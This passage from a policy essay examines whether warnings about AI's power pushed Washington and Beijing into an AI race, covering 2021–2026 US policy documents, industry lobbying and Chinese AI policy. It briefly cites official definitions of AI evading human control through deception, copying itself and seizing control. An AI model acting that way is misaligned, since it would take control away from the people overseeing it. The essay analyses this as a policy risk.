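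The nuclear and AI cases differ in more important ways. In 1939 only a government could pay for the bomb, so a letter to a president could plausibly start a weapons programme. Companies pay for most AI development today, and would do so even if no official had ever read a warning. Before Hiroshima, officials also had only the scientists' word that the bomb would work, so a warning told Roosevelt something he could not have learned in any other way. Ministers can now try AI themselves. Hatz adds that AI is software and hard to detect, that it has uses across the whole economy, and that there is no agreement about its dangers of the kind that followed Hiroshima. Most scholars in the review therefore decline to call the competition in AI an arms race, except in its military uses.

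Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what not to do, and because policymakers make it anyway. But the scholars Hatz cites admit that there was only one early nuclear age and that nobody can test what would have happened without Einstein's letter.

The shared danger was also different. Apart from accidents, a country that alone had the bomb was in no danger from its own stockpile. The danger to everyone came from a second country building one and from the war that might follow, so Frisch and Peierls's advice to build a bomb as a deterrent made sense. That advice doesn't carry over to an AI that its own builders can't control, because a second such system would protect nobody from the first.

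The physicists did consider a danger of that sort in 1942, when Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not happen, others later checked his result, and the work went on. They could answer the question with established physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a superintelligence would escape control, and they disagree about the odds.

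## American policy documents on AI, 2021 to mid-2026

Between 2021 and June 2026, two presidents, two commissions created by Congress and a consulting firm hired by the State Department produced nine documents on what the United States should do about AI. Truman's advisers argued over the hydrogen bomb mostly in secret, but these documents are public, so readers can compare their dates with those of the warnings. For each document, the table records how much power its writers thought AI would bring, whether they named loss of control or any other danger that Americans would share with their rivals, what they ordered or recommended, and whose work they credited.

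| Document | Power of AI | Shared danger | Action | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, executive summary of the final report (March 2021, advice) | "Enormous power" for countries that use it; first-mover advantages | Accidental escalation through autonomous weapons | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026; an AI-ready military by 2025 | Thomas Edison, on electricity |
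| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Great promise and great peril | Yes: models that could evade human control | Developers of the largest models report their safety tests | Earlier federal frameworks |
| Gladstone report (early 2024, advice) | Could upset world security as nuclear weapons did | Yes: loss of control is one of its two main dangers | Limits on training, a licensing agency, tighter chip controls | Interviews with more than 200 people |
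| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | Era-defining; slowness would help rivals | Partly: tests for risks from autonomous systems | Faster use by the military and spy agencies; voluntary testing | Order 14110, which called for it |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, AGI recommendation (November 2024, advice) | AGI would surpass the best human minds | None | A "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI | Nobody |
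| Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) | "Global AI dominance" is the goal | None | Undo Biden's restrictions; write an action plan | Nobody outside government |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | The winner sets world standards and gains militarily | Partly: developers don't fully understand their models | Over 90 measures, including fewer rules and faster building | Trump and Vance |
| Genesis Mission order (November 2025) | A race for global technological dominance | None | An Energy Department platform for AI in science | Trump's earlier AI policy |
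| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Makes the nation stronger | None; cyberattacks only | Cyber defence; voluntary early access to new models | The AI industry's talent |

The documents whose writers were most worried about losing control of AI also contain the most provisions for testing. From November 2024, the people who wanted speed above all hardly mentioned loss of control. This seems to count against the idea that warnings persuaded them to hurry, unless they kept the claim about AI's power and dropped the claim about its danger, as critics suspect officials of doing. Settling the question would require a passage, a witness or an adviser connecting the warners to the decisions.

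### The race before ChatGPT

American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on a research paper its writer produced with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Soon after China's plan, the consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in a sponsored magazine article that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

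Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence, according to the mandate reprinted on the website for NSCAI's *The Final Report*. Congress had therefore decided, before the commissioners first met, that the country should push ahead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

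The executive summary of the NSCAI's *Final Report* calls AI "world altering" and warns that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It recommends that Congress double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion, and that the country stay at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. It urges the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it".

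The NSCAI's commissioners did not think that AGI was close. In a January 2021 draft, the NSCAI said breakthroughs in more general AI were "decades away" and "in no way guaranteed", though it added that the United States should not shy away from working towards them. The published chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept a passage on the subject. To justify a race, the commissioners needed only the modest claim that a machine able to perceive and act faster than a person is an advantage in any field, and that China wanted it too.

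The NSCAI's commissioners did see some shared danger, fearing that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could cause conflicts to escalate unintentionally. In one chapter, they asked the government to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But they rejected a treaty against autonomous weapons because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this much distrust can produce a race even without exaggerated claims about the prize.

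The executive summary also treats unreliable AI mainly as an obstacle to using it. The commissioners wrote that if systems fail unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them and Congress won't fund them. Someone worried about loss of control would have started with the harm such systems might do.

At least two groups of warners reached the commission. The Future of Life Institute (2020), with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, sent it a joint comment. The part on infectious disease complained that the commission's early reports had ignored preparations for pandemics. The final executive summary asks for biosecurity to become "a top-tier priority". The comment may have prompted this, but the commission had already published papers on infectious disease before it arrived, and Covid was killing thousands of Americans. The summary doesn't credit the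 three groups, and a request for pandemic preparation doesn't amount to a call for a race.

The other contact was Jason Matheny, an effective altruist who was one of the fifteen commissioners and later ran RAND. He is the best candidate for a link between people who feared extinction and a decision by the American government, because he was involved in what came next.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, relying on reporting by *Wired*, traces the key work to a handful of people whose careers overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the White House science office. They included Matheny, as well as Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers.

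A man who had studied existential risk helped design a policy against Chinese AI. It is hard to tell how much that background shaped the policy, because the reasons given for such controls did not require a belief in superintelligence. In 2021 the NSCAI had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment, for competitive reasons that the other commissioners shared. The Commerce Department justified the new rules by citing China's weapons and its surveillance of its own people. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

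The controls also don't show whether fear of extinction or ordinary rivalry mattered, because either could have led to about the same decision. Someone who feared AI itself might want to slow one side down as a first step towards slowing everybody. The controls may still have intensified the race if leaders in Beijing concluded that they had to build their own chips quickly.

### Warnings in the Biden White House

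The clearest sign that warnings reached official policy is Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, five months after the CAIS statement. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a catalogue of AI laws, describes measures on innovation, American leadership, privacy, discrimination and jobs. But Biden also used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The order's legal definition of the models of concern is based partly on whether they pose a shared danger, escaping human control through deception.

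Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and had found more to worry about. A film isn't a warning by experts, and Reed said that Biden was already concerned. Still, this is one of the few accounts of how a president reacted to the subject, and it describes him responding to the danger.

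The Gladstone report went much further. In late 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, to study the threat. The report, finished in February 2024, named two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control over it, and compared the effect of advanced AI on world security to that of nuclear weapons. It recommended that Congress ban training above a certain amount of computing power without permission, and create an agency to grant that permission. The State Department said the recommendations weren't its own, and Congress passed nothing like them.

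This warning seems to have had little effect on officials in either direction. If warnings reliably pushed them towards a race, one would expect this one to have done so, since it explicitly compared AI with nuclear weapons and was written for the State Department. Its writers' own position shifted somewhat. In April 2025 two of them, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, published a study of what a government project to build superintelligence would need, which concluded that American data centres were badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. They still worried about control, but they were now also advising on how to run such a project.

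Biden's safety order led to an instruction to adopt AI faster. In section 4.8, he told his staff to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed in October 2024. In it he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI sooner and warned that the country would otherwise lose ground to its rivals. The memorandum also made the government's new AI Safety Institute responsible for voluntary tests of leading models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. A companion framework barred the agencies from some uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

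Officials worried about AI produced a memorandum that arguably sped up its military use, but the push for military AI began before that worry. The NSCAI had set 2025 as the deadline for an AI-ready military, and by Transformer's figures, the Pentagon's yearly request for AI money more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Without the worry, the memorandum would probably still have told the agencies to hurry, but it is less likely that it would have included the tests.

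Transformer reports that three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would hold a "decisive strategic advantage". That phrase comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so language from warnings about AI did reach people who advised the government. Sullivan and his colleagues came to see keeping China behind as the centre of AI policy. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China".

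Money from people who warned about AI's power helped spread these ideas. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. That connection doesn't seem to have softened the article, which suggests that the funder's network helped create a dangerous story about China.

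Transformer's account is good evidence that warnings made the government more interested in AGI, but it is suggestive at best that they changed its decisions. It describes shared employers and shared funding, but doesn't quote any official who was undecided and then won over. Its dates are also a problem. It says that fear of AGI partly drove the strategy of containing China, but that this fear spread after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the first chip controls. The belief in decisive advantage could therefore have affected only the administration's tightening of the controls in 2023 and 2024. It may have done so, and if it did, this is the strongest case in this period of a warning's language being used to support rivalry.

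In his farewell address, Biden still warned of new threats from AI unless safeguards were in place, and still insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes the address.

### "Situational Awareness" and the AGI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling systems smarter than people, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In it he made all four claims that warnings about AI usually combine. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought that AI would decide the military balance, that the Chinese Communist Party would realize this, and that people might lose control of systems they didn't understand. Transformer quotes his conclusion that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and reports that he called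 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power plants to beat China.

Aschenbrenner meant his warning as a case for racing. He wanted a large American lead because he thought it would leave time to make superintelligence safe, and he predicted that the government would eventually take over the work. He is one of the careful racers, like the founders of the AI companies. He also profited from the essay. Soon after it appeared, he started a hedge fund that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts the fund at over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial reason to want the build-out, though he argued for it before he had the fund.

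In its November 2024 annual report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended creating "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies top priority for materials. It did not mention loss of control in the recommendation.

No link has come to light between Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's recommendation, which are five months apart. The essay was known in Republican circles, since Ivanka Trump had praised it publicly that September, and a commission that had read it might well have written such a recommendation. But Transformer, which calls the essay widely read, doesn't name any official who acted on it, and Rendall and colleagues cite both texts without connecting them. The idea could also have come from elsewhere.

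The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI may have had sources other than Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. One is the commission's own mandate. Congress set it up in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China, so warning about China is largely its job. Another is the AI industry. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman asked American intelligence agencies for billions of dollars for OpenAI, saying that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." The request failed, and one official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." The comparison was thus in use seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay. A third possible source is Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armies.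 He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power.

Several people who had warned about AI's power opposed the recommendation. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that "An AGI race is a suicide race" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026, an opinion article against Trump's AI policy). *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against a Manhattan Project in March 2025, four months after the recommendation. Its co-authors include Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale AI. In January 2025, Wang had taken out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

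Schmidt and Wang would presumably say that they want America to win the ordinary competition in chips, weapons and business, and oppose only a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper does draw that distinction, but newspaper advertisements and most speeches are too short to include it.

The commission could only advise. Trump came closest to its proposal a year later, in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". But the order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and data into a platform for scientific research with AI, and doesn't call for AGI. The officials who drafted it used the Manhattan Project's prestige to promote something closer to a research infrastructure programme, and they didn't need a warning about AI's power to think of it.

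### What the companies asked for

Companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. At a Senate hearing that year on the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China to argue for more military spending, and both won large contracts, including one worth $249 million for Scale in 2022. The policy scholar Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

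In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful AI models before release. People who warn about AI supported it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians, through a website it paid for, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Here the race was used to argue against the people giving the warnings, and the argument did not rely on those warnings.

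The consultation on Trump's AI Action Plan in early 2025 can be used to test whether AI companies influenced the government or the reverse. Abiri collects the big companies' submissions. Google welcomed the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Anthropic supported the effort to strengthen American dominance. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and by Transformer's count its submission mentioned China more than thirty times and in every proposal. But the phrase Google quoted comes from Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, weeks before any company sent its comments, so on this point the companies were repeating the government's language.

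OpenAI and Google both asked Washington to override state laws on AI. OpenAI also asked for faster construction of data centres and more use of AI by government. The Action Plan that followed in July closely matches these requests. It discourages state regulation, speeds up permits for infrastructure and directs agencies, above all the Defense Department, to buy AI faster. But an administration that had revoked Biden's order on its first day would have wanted much of this anyway.

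The companies and the administration also overlapped so much that it is hard to separate them. David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy in the White House, had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. His adviser Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. No one who warned about AI's power had comparable access in 2025. Since then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz have started a political fund, which raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry.

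These officials' views on AGI matter even more for the critics' argument. Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world running on American chips and software. So the administration that proclaimed a race in the first line of its Action Plan included senior people who rejected the strongest claim about AI's power. They wanted market share and military strength, as the NSCAI had in 2021. Since they didn't believe in superintelligence, warnings about it can hardly have persuaded them to race.

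The companies also wanted different things from the race. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese laboratories, wanted the controls tightened. Because both invoked victory over China to support opposite policies, that goal doesn't seem to determine either company's position. Commercial interest predicts both positions rather well.

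Anthropic both warns about AI and lobbies on it, and Dario Amodei did both in his Senate testimony of July 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two or three years and argued that a pause would hand power to hostile countries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration. But Amodei also asked the senators for a system of testing and auditing, and in a 2025 submission Anthropic asked the government to build its own ability to assess any powerful AI system. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed that democracies race ahead together while denying chips to their rivals. He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Matheny was then running. The idea of a decisive lead can thus be traced from one warner's institution to another warner's essay. The essay appeared in the same month as Biden's national security memorandum,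 too late to have done much to shape it.

Abiri argues that national security concerns, along with commercial interests, lie at the heart of the companies' rhetoric, and that politicians of both parties share those concerns. But he rejects the conclusion that safety rules must go. He notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by dropping the rules would not last. The same figure is also a reason to doubt anyone who tells governments that being first will be decisive. Congress didn't always accept the argument that competition with China requires looser rules. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it never became law.

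### The June 2026 order and the limits of documents

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to improve their cyber defences and directs the National Security Agency to decide which new models are powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Its opening praises the industry and promises to enhance "our global AI dominance".

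The order's text contains very little about why Trump signed it. According to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), the cause was alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic was holding back because it could find weaknesses in the computers of banks, hospitals and governments. The order doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic. The first draft gave the government up to 90 days, while the companies wanted 14. The White House had invited the heads of AI companies to a signing but called it off on 21 May over worries about competitiveness, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

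Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, pressed for a delay the night before. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump then said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Geo News adds that Sacks had called the president himself, surprising White House staff who thought he supported the order.

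So a warning from an AI company led a government that disliked regulation to adopt a mild form of it. Rivalry and lobbying then cut the review period by two-thirds. The word "doomers" was meant to discredit the draft, which suggests that warnings can also make a modest precaution look like a faction's project when the White House is hostile to the people who give them. That would be a drawback of the warnings, but a different one from teaching officials that AI is powerful.

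All of this became public only through leaks to journalists, and there is no reason to think that the other eight documents had simpler origins. The published texts of the chip controls and the 2024 memorandum don't show whether Matheny or Buchanan was thinking of extinction, Taiwan or both. Official archives may eventually reveal this, as they did for the atomic bomb. Until then, the lack of a documented link between the warnings and a policy is weak evidence that there was none, particularly for the Biden officials who had the closest ties to the people giving the warnings.

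Documents also cannot show what officials would have written if nobody had warned them. The closest comparison is the NSCAI's report, which predates ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, though Matheny was on the commission. It already includes the rivalry with China, the request for funding, the military deadline and the chip controls. The documents of 2023 and 2024 mostly add safety testing, reports to the government and an official definition of losing control. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that contained the reporting rules and the definition.

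## Chinese policy documents and the reading of American warnings

Chinese officials hear Americans, often the same ones, warn both that AI may escape human control and that China must not get ahead in it. They might believe the first warning and slow down. They might instead conclude that anything Americans fear so much must be worth having, or that the talk of danger is a rival's attempt to hold China back. Critics of the warnings worry mainly about their effect on Washington, but a race also depends on China, so Beijing's interpretation matters as much.

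### The plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the planners called AI "a new focus of international competition". They noted that the main developed countries were already using it to strengthen their economies and protect their security, and urged China to build a "first-mover advantage". They wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

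The planners made strong claims about AI's power, mostly about its economic effects. They expected it to renew industry, help care for an ageing population, improve policing and the courts, and support military command. They also foresaw harm to jobs, privacy and the law, and promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. They came closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on law and ethics, where they proposed to study "robot alienation" with other countries, a phrase that suggests robots turning against people. In 2017 Beijing already treated competition as a national task and saw loss of control as something to study with other countries, but it wrote far more about competition.

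Journalists often trace the plan to AlphaGo. In an account the Asia Society carries, the investor Kai-Fu Lee says that more than 280 million Chinese people watched the program play Lee Sedol in March 2016, and that the country caught AI fever overnight. Axios (2017), citing *The New York Times*, called the Go defeat China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race.

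The dates support part of this story. The planners finished their text on 8 July 2017, six weeks after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which is very little time to prepare a cabinet plan reaching to 2030. The 2016 match is a more plausible influence, but in May 2016 Chinese officials issued an earlier AI plan, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, to carry out a 2015 State Council policy on combining the internet with industry. Provinces and companies were also making AI plans before Beijing announced its own. AlphaGo probably added urgency for officials who were already interested.

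The planners pointed to other countries' strategies. In October 2016 the Obama White House published two reports on AI. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) observe in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI* that the reports got little attention at home in the last weeks of an election campaign. The officials who wrote the main one advised that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. If the reports alarmed Beijing, it was because they showed a rival's plans to invest in AI, since the Americans had largely set the warnings aside.

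### Securing the state and the Party

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces this to China's historical anxieties about technology and the Party's concern for its own rule, both heightened by great-power rivalry. If he is right, Chinese leaders already had a reason to make strong claims about AI, regardless of what foreigners told them. He also warns that the strategy may turn policy inward and harm the industry it is supposed to help.

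Zeng's evidence is official rhetoric, which shows more about how Beijing tries to persuade its own people than about what it believes. But the government's response to ChatGPT fits his account. Zeng argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) that the chatbot's success made Chinese officials fear both losing ground to the United States and losing control over ideology at home. The government responded to the second fear by regulating generative AI. An American product caused this alarm, not an American warning. But the regulation mainly protected the Party, and a rule about what a chatbot may say about politics does little to control a superintelligence.

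Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how Beijing sees its economy and its technological standing. This finding resembles Sears's view that a state's sense of its position determines which danger it focuses on. It also implies that telling Chinese leaders they are dangerously far behind is unlikely to make them adopt stricter rules.

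Chinese leaders began to discuss the shared danger from AI in public, usually alongside a complaint about the United States. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In it, the government asked developers to keep AI under human control. It also opposed countries forming exclusive groups to obstruct others' AI development or disrupting the supply chain.

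Officials who write technical guidance have been more specific. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. Western researchers describe these fears in much the same terms, so at least some Chinese officials took the danger message as a warning. A second version followed in 2025, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports a third on 14 September 2026.

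One likely channel for these ideas is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, among its leading figures. These people can reach senior officials, as Jason Matheny could in Washington. However, the association mostly represents China abroad, and in 2025 it did not appear equipped to test advanced models.

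### "Loss of control" in 2026

China's most senior leaders warned about AI's risks in 2026. On 24 June Premier Li Qiang told a business conference in Dalian that the world could not ignore the growing risk of "losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* attributes a similar June warning to Xi, but this may have been Li's. On 8 July Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) notes that he had moved from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong.

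Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the line along with many other Chinese statements. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence and has an interest in showing that China would cooperate, so its selection is bound to favor hopeful statements.

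Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai speech are less sure what Xi meant. They call the speech his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. In January he had raised the danger only for future technologies in general. They doubt that the speech proves a fear of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. "Controllable" is an old word in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese-made technology.

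Xi also asked the audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Chinese government, 2026), a phrase Beijing often uses about American trade restrictions. So in the same speech he accepted that AI endangers everyone and rejected the argument that China's AI endangers the United States.

### Is China racing to AGI?

A country can want to spread today's AI systems through its factories, hospitals and government offices without trying to be the first to build AGI. Spreading them depends more on having cheap, reliable models than on having the best model in the world. American advocates of a race tend to assume that China wants AGI.

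They have some evidence. The 2017 planners wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", a translation of a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. The founder of DeepSeek, whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, has said he is aiming for AGI. In August 2026 the leadership invited dozens of scientists and technology experts to its summer retreat as it sought to accelerate its AI plans, according to Semafor's *China's annual summer retreat signals its AI ambitions* (2026).

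But most Chinese AI policy is about putting the technology to use. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. In the state media summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, Xi asked for self-reliance and a strong orientation toward applications, as well as new laws and risk monitoring. The 2025 Government Work Report reaffirmed a policy called "AI Plus", which China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* describes as an effort to combine the country's digital skills, manufacturing strength and huge market. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for the policy of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In October the Party's Central Committee called for AI throughout the economy in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

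In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) similarly finds considerable admiration for American leadership in Chinese military thinking, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking.

China's support for open-source AI is harder to reconcile with a race for decisive advantage. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged companies to share their technology openly. A government that expected the next model to determine which country dominates the world would presumably keep it secret. But open release helps a country that is behind by winning users abroad and weakening the leaders' business, so Beijing might stop supporting it if a Chinese company pulled ahead.

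The evidence on the whole supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China isn't set on racing to superintelligence. But China is competing hard in chips and commercial AI, and from Washington this is difficult to tell from a race to AGI. A country that wanted AI in every factory would use the same data centres and chip factories as one that wanted AGI. China may therefore be racing in these industries without racing to AGI, and Americans who cite evidence of the first often argue as if they had shown the second.

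Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely specify what China would lead in. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he points out that the United States might have the better model while China has AI in more vehicles, schools and offices. For the United States, that kind of lead would be more of a commercial concern than a military one.

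### Chips and the drive for self-reliance

China wanted to make its own chips before the American chip controls. Its planners had already listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017. But as long as Chinese companies could buy the best American chips, they had little reason to pay for worse ones made at home. By restricting those sales in October 2022, Washington gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on their own.

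Beijing's replies since then have become more urgent. At the 2025 study session, Xi called for better domestic chips and software. In its proposals for the new five-year plan, the Central Committee asked for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Semafor reports that by August 2026 the government wanted to control the entire AI supply chain, including the advanced lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, so that no foreign country could cut it off.

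Americans also made stronger claims for the controls. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials who helped design them, later joined Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI, and criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly. In May 2026, while Donald Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a report on AI leadership in 2028. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report argues that Chinese companies could narrow the gap to a few months through loopholes in the controls and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

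Another Fudan University commentary describes Anthropic's limits on military use, which had angered Pete Hegseth, as a "carefully constructed protective layer" around the company's work for the armed forces. A Chinese reader who accepts that description will also see Anthropic's warnings about AI as insincere.

In July 2026, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused them of politicizing technology and stigmatizing Chinese firms. American security agencies repeated the distillation charge in a joint advisory in September. A Chinese spokeswoman, Mao Ning, answered that China owed its AI to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Each government can now cite the other's defensive measures as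 proof of hostile intent, which is the security dilemma that John Herz described. The rivalry also affects safety policy. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that if Congress rushed AI rules into law, the United States would "lose the race to China".

The warnings probably influenced Beijing indirectly, through American controls on chip exports. Beijing would resent losing access to chips whatever reason Washington gave. But the controls also show how much the United States values AI, and they are more convincing evidence than an essay because American companies give up sales to comply. Georgii Flerov drew a similar conclusion in 1942 from missing physics articles. If belief in a decisive advantage from AI helped to tighten the controls in 2023 and 2024, it reached Beijing through a policy that harmed China. The controls may also have kept Chinese AI further behind than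 it would otherwise be, so their effect on the overall speed of AI development is uncertain.

### The answer to Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down while chip restrictions stayed in place to keep democracies ahead. Two days later Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

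On 15 September reporters asked Guo about other warnings from the American industry, several of which concerned AI killing humanity. According to ETV Bharat, he said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that no single country or company could solve the problem alone. Of the two sets of American warnings put to him within two days, Guo rejected the one that treated China as a danger and largely agreed with the other.

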